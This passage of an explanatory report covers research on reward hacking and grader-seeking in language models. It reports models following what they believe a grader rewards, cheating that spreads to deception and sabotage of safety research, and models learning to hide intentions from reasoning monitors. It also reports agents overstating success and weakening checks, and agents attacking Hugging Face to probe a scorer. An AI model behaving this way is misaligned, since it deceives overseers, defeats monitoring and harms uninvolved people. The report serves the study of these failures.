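The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 2 in the early version and by 68 in the late one. The late version followed what it believed the grader rewarded, whether that was breaking promises or being honest. It was mostly honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task done regardless. The documents didn't teach it to break promises, since it had broken them about as often before the fine-tuning as in the 87% condition.

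The same thing happened, to a lesser degree, with choices that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version did, whether the grader conflicted with the leadership, users or EU law. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. Changes were much smaller in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

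Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it found that a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the model they started from already favoured the grader. Whatever the cause, the growth in o3's lean towards the grader during training is more convincing than its level at any one point.

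Of these observations, this one comes closest to varying the training pressure, but it comes from a single training run, with no parallel run that differed only in the pressure. The researchers considered other explanations, such as a greater ability to absorb the documents, and found none that accounted for the change. They also tested models that others had trained to reward hack. On one coding feature, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for a reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the reward-hacking version and 2 for the original.

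Some models use their beliefs about the grader to decide what to do, at least in tasks that resemble their training. This doesn't show that they are grader-optimizers, models whose main or only goal is a high rating. The researchers' measure would also detect a model that satisfies graders to protect some other goal. They expect the tendency to vary with the kind of task, so the same model might think about graders in coding tasks and about pleasing the user in conversation. The o3 versions they tested also had no safety training.

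### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggests that rewarding a model for cheating on tests can also change how it behaves elsewhere. The researchers studied reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training the company uses for its products. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

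Inoculation prompting worked better. During training, engineers tell the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that exploits a test is following instructions. Nobody understands very well why this helps, and other researchers have since found gaps in the method. Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one defence among several. If it works because the exploit no longer counts as disobedience, then what a model learns from an exploit depends on whether the exploit was allowed, as well as on the reward.

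OpenAI ran some of the same evaluations on o3 in its metagaming study and found no misaligned behaviour. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because o3 rarely succeeded at reward hacking during the training in question and so received little reward for it.

The argument about strong search concerns which options an agent will find when its values already contain errors. Anthropic's result is about an earlier stage, when a flawed coding test may help produce those errors. Developers who treat such flaws as a nuisance confined to coding could therefore be underestimating them.

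Developers often use another AI to read a model's reasoning, which can reveal cheating. Rewarding the model for reasoning that passes this check is riskier, because the monitor becomes another imperfect evaluator that the model can learn to exploit. Rogero cites experiments in which models trained this way learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

### How much harm has followed

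Most of the known damage has been small, such as misleading benchmark results, unreliable code and bad chatbot advice. But Rogero reports that the research group Transluce looked through transcripts of real users' coding sessions and often found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case, where "severe" could mean either that the behaviour was flagrant or that its consequences were serious.

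A much more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded in August that they apparently did so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Interest in a scorer can thus lead agents to harm people who have nothing to do with the task. This doesn't show that the agents care about scores in general, since the evaluation gave them a score to pursue. The harm was also far less than the destruction that Marklund and colleagues call catastrophic.

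Mild consequences so far are not much reassurance about more capable systems. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol states that current models' limited capability does more than their alignment to limit the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. METR takes some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because a company that catches this much would probably also catch something worse. But METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misbehavior, because they may have learned to avoid detection.
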